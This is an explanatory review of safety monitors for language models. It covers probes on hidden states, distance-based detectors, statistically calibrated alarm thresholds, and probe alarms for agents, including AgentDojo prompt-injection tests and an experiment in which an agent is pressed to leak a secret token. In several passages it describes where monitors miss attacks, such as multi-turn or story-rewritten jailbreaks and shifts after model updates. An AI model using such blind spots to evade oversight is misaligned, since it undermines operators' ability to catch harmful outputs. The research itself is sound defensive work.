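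Cunningham and colleagues then trialed the system alongside the existing safeguards, on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, for a month from December 1, 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges that the probe passed on ended with a flag. The false alarm rate was therefore at most about 0.05%, and presumably lower because some flags would have been correct. The paper contrasts the 0.05% with 0.38% in an earlier publication. But its own comparison gives 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.036% for the cascade without a probe, so the probe made the system need much less computation without reducing refusals any further. The detection rate on real traffic is unknown because nobody can count the harmful exchanges that the system missed.

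Google has also put probes into its Gemini products, drawing on work by Kramár and colleagues. Their experimental cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. It accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the higher one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending 8% of the prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide.

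Their paper gives false alarm rates for test sets but not for real traffic. The selected probe, which uses rolling attention, flagged 0.7% of harmless short coding requests, and Flash flagged 0.3%. On their overall error measure, which penalizes false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily, the selected probe scored 2.6%, Flash 2.0% and the plain linear probe 6.2%. According to the text, one variant of the probe beat all the language models, but in the results table it scored 2.5%, worse than both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

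### Labels or a record of normal text

Researchers have also adapted distance monitors to language models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) fits a normal distribution to vectors that the model computes for its training inputs, and another to those for its outputs. The monitor then measures the Mahalanobis distance of a new text from each. A refinement subtracts the distance from a second, broader distribution:

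relative distance = D(h; training text) − D(h; background text)

Features that make a text unusual by any standard, such as a strange layout, increase both distances. Subtracting one distance from the other partly cancels their effect, so the difference depends more on whether the text suits this model.

A single normal distribution often fits a language model's hidden states poorly. *Rainproof* (2022) shows that a translation model's hidden states can form several separate clusters, with the mean of the fitted distribution between them. For an image classifier, fitting one distribution per class avoids much of this problem, but text generation has no classes to divide the data.

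Even a better-fitting distribution doesn't separate unusual text from harmful text. In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025), a Mahalanobis monitor built only from harmless examples detected attacks on a vision-language model almost perfectly, but the harmless test cases came from the same collection as those examples. When another detector of this kind was given harmless inputs from a new source, many of its alarms were false. The paper's own method also uses malicious examples and compares an input's distance to both groups.

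The choice of layer also matters. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that prompts disguising a harmful request tend to lie near malicious prompts in the early layers and move towards harmless ones in the deeper layers, so a distance measured only at a deep layer could miss them. The paper's method follows each prompt through all the layers, while *TrajGuard* (2026) follows the distance from harmless examples over the course of the reply.

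Labels are probably better for any harm that developers can describe and collect examples of. A record of normal text is more useful for harms that nobody has labelled, and *Trust The Typical* (2026) gives this reason for learning from safe text alone. In the two-neuron example, a new kind of harm could affect a third neuron to which the probe gives no weight, so the distance from normal text would increase while the probe's score stayed the same.

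The two methods can also work together. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures how far an input is from both the safe and the unsafe examples used to train a guard model. If an input is far from both, it is unlike what the guard was trained on, so the guard's verdict is less reliable. Sending such inputs to a slower check seems more sensible than refusing them, since many will be harmless.

### Surface cues and changed data

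A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of labeled examples, which may not be harm. If most harmful training prompts are commands and most harmless ones are questions, a probe can score well by detecting commands. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes with over 98% accuracy on data like their training data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other datasets. Some had an accuracy near zero, which is far worse than guessing on a balanced test. This could happen if a test set contained only harmful prompts and the probe classified nearly all of them as harmless.

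Oldfield and colleagues' results show a milder version of the problem. Their linear probes had F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.98 on prompts held out from the training set, but 0.83 to 0.88 on the separate test set. A designer who tested only on the held-out prompts would have expected far fewer errors.

One remedy is to train on harmless text that looks harmful. Kramár and colleagues included questions about famous security breaches and requests to check code for weaknesses. Their selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of such prompts in the test set, compared with 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it evidently did more than react to security vocabulary. The probe missed more attacks than Flash when they developed over several turns of conversation (26% compared with 14%) and when another model had rewritten them as stories (42% compared with 21%). More varied training data therefore help but don't remove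 the weakness. Kramár and colleagues recommend cascades partly because large language models perform better on unfamiliar data.

### After a model update

A probe is trained on the hidden states of one particular model. If the developer trains that model further, the same text produces different hidden states, and the existing probe may become less accurate. A guard model that reads only text doesn't have this problem.

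*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for four purposes on two language models before and after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, which continues the training on new examples, did so in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and those that separate unsafe requests from harmless lookalikes were the most stable.

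New probes trained on the updated models recovered nearly all of the loss, so the information was still in the hidden states but in a different direction. Duan therefore tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same texts through the old and new models and learns a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones, which the original probe can read. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, which was Duan's threshold for success. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by describing each hidden state relative to a set of reference examples, which the new model can also process.

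After a model update, a probe's old threshold can fail even if its AUROC is still good. If an update adds 1 to every score, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but many more harmless texts may cross the threshold. Shire and Kim found large changes of this kind in public models. In the worst case, going from a base model to its instruction-tuned version raised the false alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12% but lowered the AUROC by only 0.006. An update to another model cut the false alarm rate by about 95% but also cut the detection rate from 74% to 37%, and again the AUROC hardly changed.

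A check based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases in which the false alarm rate had at least doubled or halved. Shire and Kim's alternative flagged 92% of them and correctly cleared 90% of the cases with smaller changes. It runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and estimates the new false alarm rate from the mean and spread of their scores.

The simplest repair is to choose a new threshold from the scores of the stored prompts. This brought the false alarm rate back to its 1% target in all nine cases of the first experiment. Mapping the hidden states back often did not restore the rate, even though it preserved the AUROC. Harmless prompts can't be used to measure how much harm the probe still detects at the new threshold, so the developer also needs to keep some labelled harmful prompts and test the probe on them after every update.

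## Choosing an alarm threshold with a statistical guarantee

After a model update, Shire and Kim chose a new threshold for their probes from the scores of stored harmless prompts. A threshold that triggers false alarms on 1% of the stored prompts may trigger them on 2% of new ones, because the stored prompts are a limited sample. Researchers had already worked out how to account for this sampling error when setting a confidence threshold for image classifiers.

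### Classifiers that decline to answer

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) turned a trained network into a selective classifier without retraining it. They chose a confidence threshold below which the classifier declines to answer. The designer sets a target error rate for the images the classifier does answer, and a small allowed probability δ of missing that target.

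The method sorts m labelled images by confidence and tries about log₂ m thresholds in a binary search. At each one, it counts the k errors among the a images that the classifier would answer. It then computes the highest true error rate b that is still compatible with so few errors:

Σ_{j=0..k} C(a, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(a−j) = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉

The left side is the probability of k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. For example, if the classifier answers 1,000 images without an error, the left side is (1 − b)^1000, which equals 0.001 when b is 0.69%. If b is below the target, the search tries a lower threshold so that the classifier answers more images. Otherwise it tries a higher one. The search divides δ by the number of thresholds it tries because each threshold is another chance to get a low error count by luck.

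Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with 93.5% accuracy, using δ = 0.001. They chose the threshold on about 5,000 images and tested it on another 5,000.

| Target error rate | Images answered | Error rate on those images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

The error rate stayed below the target in all six settings tested, but the published values of b look too low. At the 1% target, the figures imply about 31 errors among 3,900 answered images. For those counts, the formula gives a b of about 1.5%, but the paper reports 0.99%.

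At the same target, the classifier withheld roughly 89% of its wrong answers and 17% of its correct ones. The method limits the errors that get through but doesn't directly control the false alarm rate. A designer who mainly wants to avoid interrupting good outputs would set a limit on the false alarm rate instead.

### False alarms over many steps

If a monitor of a language model raises a false alarm at 5% of steps, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n steps is

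1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

If a monitor has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40.1% for a safe output of 10 steps and 64.2% for one of 20 steps. Scores within one output usually resemble each other, so the real figure is probably lower, but the designer has to measure it to know how much lower. The guarantee therefore has to cover the whole output rather than each step separately.

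In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee for a simple monitor. After each step t, a verifier gives a score s_t, its estimate of the probability that the output is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time s_t falls below a constant threshold τ. A safe output causes a false alarm exactly when its lowest score is below τ. The calculation of τ therefore uses only the lowest score from each output, and it doesn't matter how the scores within an output depend on each other.

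*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) shows with an example that raising an alarm whenever the verifier's probability of correctness is below 1% can give a false alarm rate far above 1%, even if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose that 99,000 of 100,000 outputs each have a 0.5% chance of being correct and the other 1,000 each have a 50% chance. Then 495 of the low-scoring outputs are correct, and so are 500 of the others. The monitor stops all the low-scoring outputs, including 495 of the 995 correct ones, so its false alarm rate is about 50%.

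### Conformal risk control

Schirmer and colleagues set the threshold with a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*. It needs a calibration set with n safe outputs. If R is the share of them that would cause a false alarm at threshold τ, and α is the target false alarm rate, the designer picks the largest τ for which

(n/(n+1)) · R + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

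With k false alarms, R is k/n and the left side becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1). For n = 99 and a target of 5%, (k + 1)/100 must not exceed 0.05, so the designer can accept at most 4 false alarms. She sorts the 99 outputs by their lowest score, in ascending order, and uses the fifth score as the threshold. If the first five scores are 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19 and 0.24, the threshold is 0.24, and four outputs fall below it.

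The guarantee assumes that the calibration outputs and the new one are exchangeable (their order carries no information). If the new output is also safe, its lowest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. That score falls below the threshold only if it is one of the five lowest, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. Accepting a fifth false alarm in the calibration set would raise this to 6%. The guarantee does not depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the verifier is.

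Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a more general result for any bounded loss that can only move in one direction as the threshold rises. The false alarm rate meets this condition because raising the threshold can only add alarms. The error rate among released outputs, which Geifman and El-Yaniv controlled, does not meet it, because a higher threshold might remove a larger share of the correct outputs than of the wrong ones and so increase the error rate. Without the condition, the method can miss its target by almost any amount.

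### A guarantee for one particular threshold

The 5% in this guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. A designer has only one calibration set, so the actual false alarm rate may be higher. In the example with 99 outputs, there is a 44% chance that the threshold's true false alarm rate is above 5%, and a 9% chance that it is above 8%.

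The same variation appears in an experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues, in which a network marked polyps in medical images. They wanted it to miss at most 10% of the polyp pixels and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The network missed 9.87% on average, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so it must have missed more than 10% on many of the splits.

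Schirmer and colleagues therefore also test a stricter version, based on 2021 work by Bates and colleagues. It computes an upper confidence bound U(τ) on the true false alarm rate and picks the largest τ for which U(τ) ≤ α. The true rate then stays at or below α for all but a fraction δ of possible calibration sets.

With 99 safe outputs, a target of 5% and δ = 10%, the designer can accept only one false alarm instead of four. Two would be too many because a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 5% has a 12% chance of causing two or fewer in this sample, which exceeds δ. The stricter version therefore sets a lower threshold and detects fewer unsafe outputs. More calibration data narrows this gap, but with very few examples no useful threshold meets the guarantee.

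### Evidence that builds up over steps

A monitor with a single threshold reacts only to the lowest score so far. It treats an output with one score of 0.3 exactly like an output with ten, although ten low scores may be much stronger evidence of a problem. E-valuator, the method of Sadhuka and colleagues, uses the whole history of scores. They designed it for language models that carry out a task in steps, where an output counts as wrong if the final result is wrong. Its signal is a ratio:

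M_t = p(s_1, …, s_t | wrong) / p(s_1, …, s_t | correct)

The ratio is high when the scores so far are more typical of wrong outputs than of correct ones. Nobody knows these two probabilities, so E-valuator trains a small classifier for each step, which estimates from the scores so far the probability g_t that the final result will be correct. If π is the share of correct outputs in the calibration set, Bayes' rule gives

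M_t = (1 − g_t)/g_t · π/(1 − π)

For example, suppose 60% of the calibration outputs are correct. If g_t is 0.2 after three steps, M_t is 4 · 1.5 = 6. If g_t falls to 0.05 after five steps, M_t rises to 19 · 1.5 = 28.5.

To keep the chance of a false alarm on a correct output to at most α, the monitor can raise an alarm when M_t reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a target of 5%. On a correct output, M_t behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game that she enters with one unit. Since she neither gains nor loses on average, her chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The guarantee therefore holds for outputs of any length, including those longer than any in the calibration set, and the designer needs no labelled data to choose the threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues also show that, for wrong outputs, the logarithm of M_t grows at least as fast on average as that of any other signal with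 the same fair-game property.

All this requires the exact ratio, but E-valuator only estimates it. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore recommend a calibrated threshold instead of 1/α. They record the highest M_t of each correct output in a separate part of the calibration set, and choose the threshold from these values so that the target holds with high probability. This is essentially the stricter procedure described above, applied to M_t instead of the verifier's score. E-valuator's remaining advantage is that M_t combines the evidence from all steps, but the designer must reserve some of the calibration data to train the classifiers.

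On six datasets, E-valuator caught at least as many wrong outputs as any competing method that kept its false alarm rate within the target. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, it detected 78% of wrong outputs at a target false alarm rate of 40%. The same calibration procedure applied to the verifier's raw scores detected 36%. Some of this difference comes from a stricter threshold, since the raw scores led to a false alarm rate of 12%, compared with 31% for E-valuator. The threshold may have been stricter because the verifier wrote its probabilities as text. If it favoured round numbers, many outputs had the same lowest score, and the threshold could only move in large jumps.

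### Tests on mathematics and harmful text

Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions of the single threshold with both versions of E-valuator, using the same verifier scores for all four. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the verifier scored each step of a solution. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B, an older and much smaller model, solved 26%. With a 5% false alarm target, the monitor may therefore stop up to 45 correct solutions per 1,000 problems for Haiku but only 13 for Mistral.

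The experiments also used two datasets of harmful text. One contains Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to provoke a language model into harmful replies. Llama Guard scored each conversation after every turn. The other is FineHarm, where the smaller version of the SCM detector scored each token.

| Dataset | Step | Highest detection rate | Earliest alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
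| MATH | One reasoning step | E-valuator with threshold 1/α, at low targets | Single threshold |
| Red-teaming conversations | One turn | E-valuator with calibrated threshold | Single threshold |
| FineHarm | One token | Single threshold | Single threshold |

The false alarm rates stayed within the target, except that E-valuator with the threshold 1/α exceeded the targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions, presumably because of errors in the estimated ratios. Its detection rate on MATH is therefore high partly because it raised more alarms than the target allows. With a calibrated threshold, E-valuator detected about as many wrong solutions as the stricter version of the single threshold. Conformal risk control detected somewhat more than the stricter version, as expected from its higher threshold.

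The single threshold may have done best on FineHarm because each step there is a token. E-valuator requires a classifier for every token position, and few calibration responses are long enough to train the classifiers for later positions.

On MATH, the single-threshold monitors raised correct alarms about halfway through the solution on average, and E-valuator raised them much later. In Sadhuka and colleagues' test on MATH, with a target of 30%, E-valuator was instead the fastest, taking 5.5 steps on average to flag a wrong solution, while the other methods took at least 6.8.

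One reason for the disagreement may be the verifier. Sadhuka and colleagues used an older one with an AUROC of only 0.69 on this dataset, and combining many scores should help most when each score is unreliable. The measure of detection delay may also contribute, because Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the wrong outputs that a monitor catches. Suppose monitor A catches 50 wrong solutions, each after 30% of its steps. Monitor B catches the same 50 equally early and another 30 after 90% of their steps. B's average delay is 52.5%, compared with 30% for A, although B is never later than A. A fair comparison of the two monitors' speed would use only the outputs that both catch.

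### The verifier matters more than the method

The detection rate was close to 100% on FineHarm but stayed below 80% on the red-teaming conversations. SCM's developers had trained it on FineHarm's training set, while Llama Guard had no special training for unfinished conversations. This difference between the datasets seems more important than the choice between a single threshold and E-valuator.

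In a second experiment, on Mistral's solutions, Schirmer and colleagues changed only the signal, replacing the verifier's score with the lowest token probability in each step. The lowest probability worked best among the ways of combining token probabilities that they tried. Near a false alarm target of 30%, monitors using the verifier detected over 90% of the wrong solutions, while those using token probabilities detected about half. Random alarms at that rate would catch 30%, so token probability contains some information, but using it to save computation means missing many wrong solutions that the verifier would detect.

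Both signals come with the same guarantee because it covers only the false alarm rate, not detection. A monitor that ignores the text and stops 5% of outputs at random also has a false alarm rate of 5%. The designer has to measure the detection rate separately, on labelled unsafe outputs.

If the calibration set has enough unsafe outputs, she can limit missed detections instead of false alarms. The formula is the same, but R is now the share of unsafe outputs that the monitor misses, and she picks the smallest threshold that meets the target. Schirmer and colleagues found that this worked on MATH, though low targets for missed detections led to high false alarm rates, especially for Haiku. No threshold can keep both rates low when the signal is weak.

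They say that E-valuator can't limit missed detections, while Sadhuka and colleagues say that it can if the designer swaps the two hypotheses. Both claims are reasonable. The swapped test treats the output as wrong until there is enough evidence that it is correct. It can therefore clear an output early, but it can flag one only at the end, if it hasn't cleared it by then. That is too late for a monitor that is supposed to stop harmful text.

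The false alarm rate is also an average over all safe outputs. If 10% of safe outputs concern medicine, a monitor could stop 41% of those and 1% of the rest and still have an overall false alarm rate of 5%. An operator who cares about medical questions would need a separate calibration set for them.

### When deployment differs from calibration

Exchangeability fails if users start asking different questions, if attackers adapt to the monitor, or if the developer updates the model. The calibration outputs then no longer represent new outputs, and the calculated rate may be wrong by any amount. Some of the probe thresholds that Shire and Kim tested failed this way after model updates.

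Two papers from 2026 study this problem for systems that limit the error rate among released outputs, like the selective classifier. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, begins with a limit that applies even without any change in the data. If a model is wrong on a share μ of its outputs and the target is α, a lower share, the system must withhold at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

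of all outputs. Suppose that 24 of 100 outputs are wrong and the target is 10%. Even a perfect monitor, which withholds only wrong outputs, must withhold 15.6% of the total before the share of errors among the rest falls to 10%. A real monitor also withholds some correct outputs, so it needs to withhold more. This limit doesn't apply to a false alarm target, which a monitor can always meet by raising no alarms.

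Kotte tried three ways of setting the threshold on 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with targets of at most 20%. The best method found a guaranteed threshold in only 80 cases, or 11%. In the main test, all 80 thresholds met their targets on new data from the same dataset.

The results were much worse when Kotte set the threshold on one dataset, such as trivia questions, and used it on another, such as Natural Questions. The error rate among released outputs exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 tests. Adjusting the threshold after each observed error didn't reduce the number of tests that missed the target. The tests were very demanding because the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new data, but an operator may not know the new error rate in advance.

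In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) consider a hospital that retrains its question-answering model every week on its own cases. Each update changes both the answers and their confidence scores, so old calibration data stop being representative. Their method keeps calibrating while the system runs. For each of 15 candidate thresholds, it keeps a running total, like E-valuator's M_t, that grows with the evidence that answers passing the threshold meet the error target. The system uses the most permissive threshold with enough evidence and releases no answers if no threshold has enough.

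In live tests with five combinations of model and dataset, where the model was retrained between rounds, the method never exceeded its target and released at least half of the answers. However, the targets were lenient, at 15% to 40%. Khosravi and Huo also ran 16 tests with the questions in deliberately difficult orders. Their method again never exceeded the target, while ordinary conformal risk control exceeded it in 4 tests. But their method released no answers in 9 of the 16 tests, which contradicts their claim that it released answers in every test.

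The method doesn't need exchangeability, but it assumes that safe thresholds change only slowly between recalibrations. Its guarantee also allows a margin above the target, which shrinks as the system releases more answers. The method is hard to use in practice mainly because it needs a reliable check of every answer, including those it withholds. No program can reliably decide whether a reply encourages self-harm, for example, though one can compare a drug dose with a table of limits. For most harmful text, the available check is a verifier that makes errors, which is why the monitor was needed.

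If unsafe outputs are rare, an operator can track the false alarm rate without labels. Suppose that at most 0.1% of outputs are unsafe and the monitor raises an alarm on 2% of all traffic. The false alarm rate must then be between 1.9% and about 2%, however many unsafe outputs the monitor catches. The operator can't estimate the detection rate this way, because it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

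## An audit of probes used as alarms for language-model agents

A threshold guarantee for single outputs doesn't transfer directly to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools. An agent asked to pay a bill may read an email, look up an account and make a transfer, with a new model call at each step, and it may start again if an attempt fails. An alarm at any point interrupts the task, so operators need to know how many tasks will have a false alarm, but researchers usually score probes on single calls or attempts. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) examines whether probes that rank cases well would also make usable alarms.

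### Counting false alarms by the task

If a probe has a 5% false alarm rate on each of ten attempts at a task, the chance of at least one false alarm during the task can range from 5%, if the false alarms always occur together, to 50%, if they never do. It is about 40% if they are independent. Neither the rate per attempt nor the AUROC over attempts is enough to determine the rate for the whole task.

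Gao therefore reduces each task to at most two numbers, the highest score among its safe attempts and the highest among its unsafe ones. A task can have both because the model samples its words at random, so it may act safely on one attempt and unsafely on the next. Suppose two safe attempts score 0.2 and 0.6 and an unsafe one scores 0.5. With a threshold of 0.55, the task counts as both a false alarm and a missed detection.

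*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) shows how much a probe's false-alarm rate depends on whether it is measured per call or per episode. In the experiment, one agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as an access token, and a probe read the second agent's hidden states before each call. At a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls, the probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. But stopping an episode at any alarm would have stopped most of the harmless episodes, since the test episodes had about 20 scored calls each, which gave the probe many chances to raise a false alarm.

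### Four settings and a frozen procedure

Gao tested probes in four settings:

| Setting | Event to predict | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | The input describes a high-stakes situation | One input |
| LASR | The model will refuse a request | One request |
| AgentDojo | The agent will follow an instruction that an attacker hid in a tool's result | One task, ten attempts |
| ST-WebAgentBench | The agent will fail at a task in a web application | One task template |

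Only the last two involve agents, and a refusal is not a harm. AgentDojo is the closest to a real safety alarm. The probe there reads the agent's hidden states just after the agent receives the attacker's text and before its next action.

In each setting, Gao compared a probe with a text monitor, and with a joint monitor that combines the two. The text monitor for Models Under Pressure used only patterns of words, while the others also used forecasts from a language model with 14 billion parameters. The procedure had five steps:

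1. Define the event, the unit, the moment when the monitor reads its input, and the text visible at that moment.
2. Split the data so that no task appears in more than one of the training, calibration and test sets.
3. Train the monitors and fix every setting, including the layer the probe reads.
4. Choose the thresholds from the safe calibration tasks alone.
5. Run the test once, keep the attempts that crashed, and change nothing afterwards.

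Gao also required a detection rate of at least 80% at false alarm budgets of both 5% and 10%. For the two agent settings, Gao fixed the procedure before generating the test data. The other two settings used existing benchmarks whose earlier results were known. In LASR, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, but excluding them lowered the joint monitor's detection rate at the 5% budget only from 71.9% to 70.7%.

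### High AUROC with low detection rates

None of the monitors met the 80% requirement:

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | Detected, 5% budget | Detected, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Text | 0.940 | 37.8% | 66.6% |
| Models Under Pressure | Joint | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| LASR | Text | 0.899 | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| LASR | Joint | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 5.3% | 57.9% |
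| AgentDojo | Probe | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo | Joint | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Probe | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

A high AUROC can go with very poor detection. As an extreme example, suppose that 8% of safe cases score higher than every unsafe case, and the other 92% score lower than every unsafe case. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold that keeps the false alarm rate at 5% detects no unsafe cases.

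Something similar happened on AgentDojo with a secondary probe, which averaged the hidden states over the whole request. Its AUROC was 0.922, yet it detected none of the 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt at the 5% setting and only four at the 10% setting. The contrast is a little exaggerated, since the AUROC compares single attempts while the detection rate counts tasks.

The main AgentDojo monitors had a different problem at the 10% setting, which was false alarms. The probe raised them on 14 of the 75 tasks that had a safe attempt (18.7%), and the joint monitor on 15 (20.0%).

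Gao labels the AgentDojo test too small because it had 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt, and the rule fixed in advance required 40. Two more tasks would hardly have changed the conclusion at the 5% setting, where the probe detected 2 of the 38. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 0.6% to 17.8%, far below the required 80%.

The number of attempts has a larger effect. When Gao used only the first attempt at each task and recalibrated, the text monitor had a detection rate of 35.7% at the 5% setting, compared with 5.3% for ten attempts. Depending on which one of the ten attempts was used, its detection rate at the 10% setting ranged from 4.8% to 94.4%. The AgentDojo figures are therefore a poor guide to how these monitors would perform on an agent that tries each task once.

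### The minimum number of safe tasks

The strictest threshold that calibration data can supply is the highest score of any safe task in the set. If a threshold has a true false alarm rate of a, the chance that m independent safe tasks all stay at or below it is (1 − a)^m. For the highest calibration score to be a valid threshold, this chance must be no greater than d, the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. This gives

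m ≥ log(d) / log(1 − a)

With a and d both at 5%, the minimum is 59 tasks, because 0.95^59 is 4.8% and 0.95^58 is 5.1%. If the budget a is raised to 10% and d stays at 5%, the minimum is 29. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 safe calibration tasks, which is too few for either budget but enough for one of about 12.2%. Gao's procedure set no threshold there and so raised no alarms, which Gao reports as an abstention rather than a false alarm rate of zero.

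The formula predates language-model monitors. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives it for any classifier that must keep one kind of error below a limit. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) applies it to the diagnosis of mesothelioma, a rare cancer. Limiting missed cases to 5% with 95% confidence would require setting aside 59 patients with the disease for calibration, but the dataset had only 31.

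The m tasks must also be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one task. Even 59 tasks are only enough to set a threshold, which may be much stricter than necessary. Models Under Pressure had 69 safe calibration inputs, so at the 5% budget Gao had to use the highest score among them. The joint monitor's false alarm rate on the test set was only 0.7%. Its detection rate of 64.2% is therefore partly a result of the small calibration set, since more safe inputs would probably have allowed a lower threshold.

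### Three causes of failure

Gao distinguishes three reasons why a probe can fail as an alarm, and a different number reveals each:

| Cause | Number to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too little calibration data | Independent safe tasks, compared with the minimum | ST-WebAgentBench: 23, with 29 needed for a 10% budget |
| Some safe cases score as high as unsafe ones | Detection rate at a valid threshold | AgentDojo probe, 5% budget: 2 of 38 |
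| Calibration tasks differ from those in use | False alarm rate on new tasks, compared with the upper bound from calibration | AgentDojo probe, 10% budget: 18.7%, with a bound of 8.9% |

More calibration data fixes only the first problem. LASR had 372 safe calibration requests, and the probe still detected only 74.8% at the 5% budget when Gao dropped the statistical safety margin and used a lower threshold.

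Better separation requires a better signal, or training that concentrates on the safe cases that look most suspicious. In an exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained a probe to rank well only where the false alarm rate is at most 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1% with fewer false alarms, so choosing the probe with the higher AUROC would have given a worse alarm at that budget. However, a similar attempt for the 5% budget lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%, so the method is not reliable.

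The excess false alarms on AgentDojo are unlikely to be due to chance. If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms in 75 tasks would have been about 0.2%. The test tasks were new, and the scores were evidently distributed differently on them. Errors also clustered by application. At the 5% setting, both of the text monitor's false alarms occurred in tasks that used Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its false alarm rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

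### What hidden states can add to the text

A frozen model computes its hidden states A from the text it has read, O, so A = f(O). Once O is known, A is fixed and can't reveal anything more about the outcome Y. In the notation of information theory,

I(Y; A | O) = 0

Any alarm rule h(A) is also a rule about the text, h(f(O)), because anyone with the text and a copy of the model could recompute the hidden states and apply the probe. So a probe's success is not evidence that the hidden states contain an intention that the text could not reveal.

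A probe can still be useful, because the argument assumes a text monitor that can learn any rule. A small text classifier would have to learn from a few labelled examples what the language model has already extracted from the text. The probe reuses that information from the model's hidden states. In Gao's measurements on the AgentDojo model, saving those states added no measurable delay for one request and 0.067% for eight processed together.

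How much the probe helps depends on the text monitor. At the 5% budget, adding the probe raised detection by 26 percentage points on Models Under Pressure, where the text monitor used only patterns of words, and by 11 points on LASR, but it didn't raise detection on AgentDojo. In Raghav's experiment, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on one model, compared with 0.75 for a commercial text monitor without special training. But a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.96 when trained on the same labelled calls, so most of the probe's advantage came from the labels.

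The limit doesn't apply if the text monitor has access to less text than the model does. Some models write private reasoning before they answer, and an outside monitor may not receive it. Hidden states computed from that reasoning can contain information that the visible text lacks.

### Early warnings from PrefixGuard

The gap between ranking and alarms also appears in monitors other than probes. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained monitors on records of what agents did, without using hidden states. The method sorts each step into fixed fields, such as the tool, its result and its status. A small network then estimates the risk that the run will fail within the next three steps.

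They measured ranking by AUPRC, the precision averaged over all detection rates. Random scores have an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases, so it has no fixed chance level. These are results from the first version of the paper, with thresholds set for false alarms on at most 10% of successful runs:

| Benchmark | AUPRC | AUPRC by chance | Failed runs flagged | Flagged before the last four steps |
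|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, web browsing | 0.900 | 0.363 | 28.7% | 0.7% |
| SkillsBench, coding | 0.533 | 0.092 | 95.4% | 3.9% |
| TerminalBench, command line | 0.557 | 0.070 | 96.5% | 17.8% |

The monitor with the highest AUPRC performed worst as an alarm. About 92% of the WebArena runs failed, so a monitor could score well just by recognizing that a run was near its end, even if it couldn't tell failures from successes. In a revised version that included more recent agents in the WebArena runs, the monitor flagged 51% of failed runs before their last step, but the average lead time was still only 3.5% of the run's length.

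The results on TerminalBench are more promising than those in Gao's agent settings. The monitor caught nearly all failures, with false alarms on about 10% of successful runs, and some warnings came early enough to act on.

### Hard tasks, surface cues and the value of stopping

A monitor may also get a high AUROC by recognizing difficult tasks rather than failing runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that an agent tried ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, although it ignores what happens during each run and so can't distinguish two attempts at the same task.

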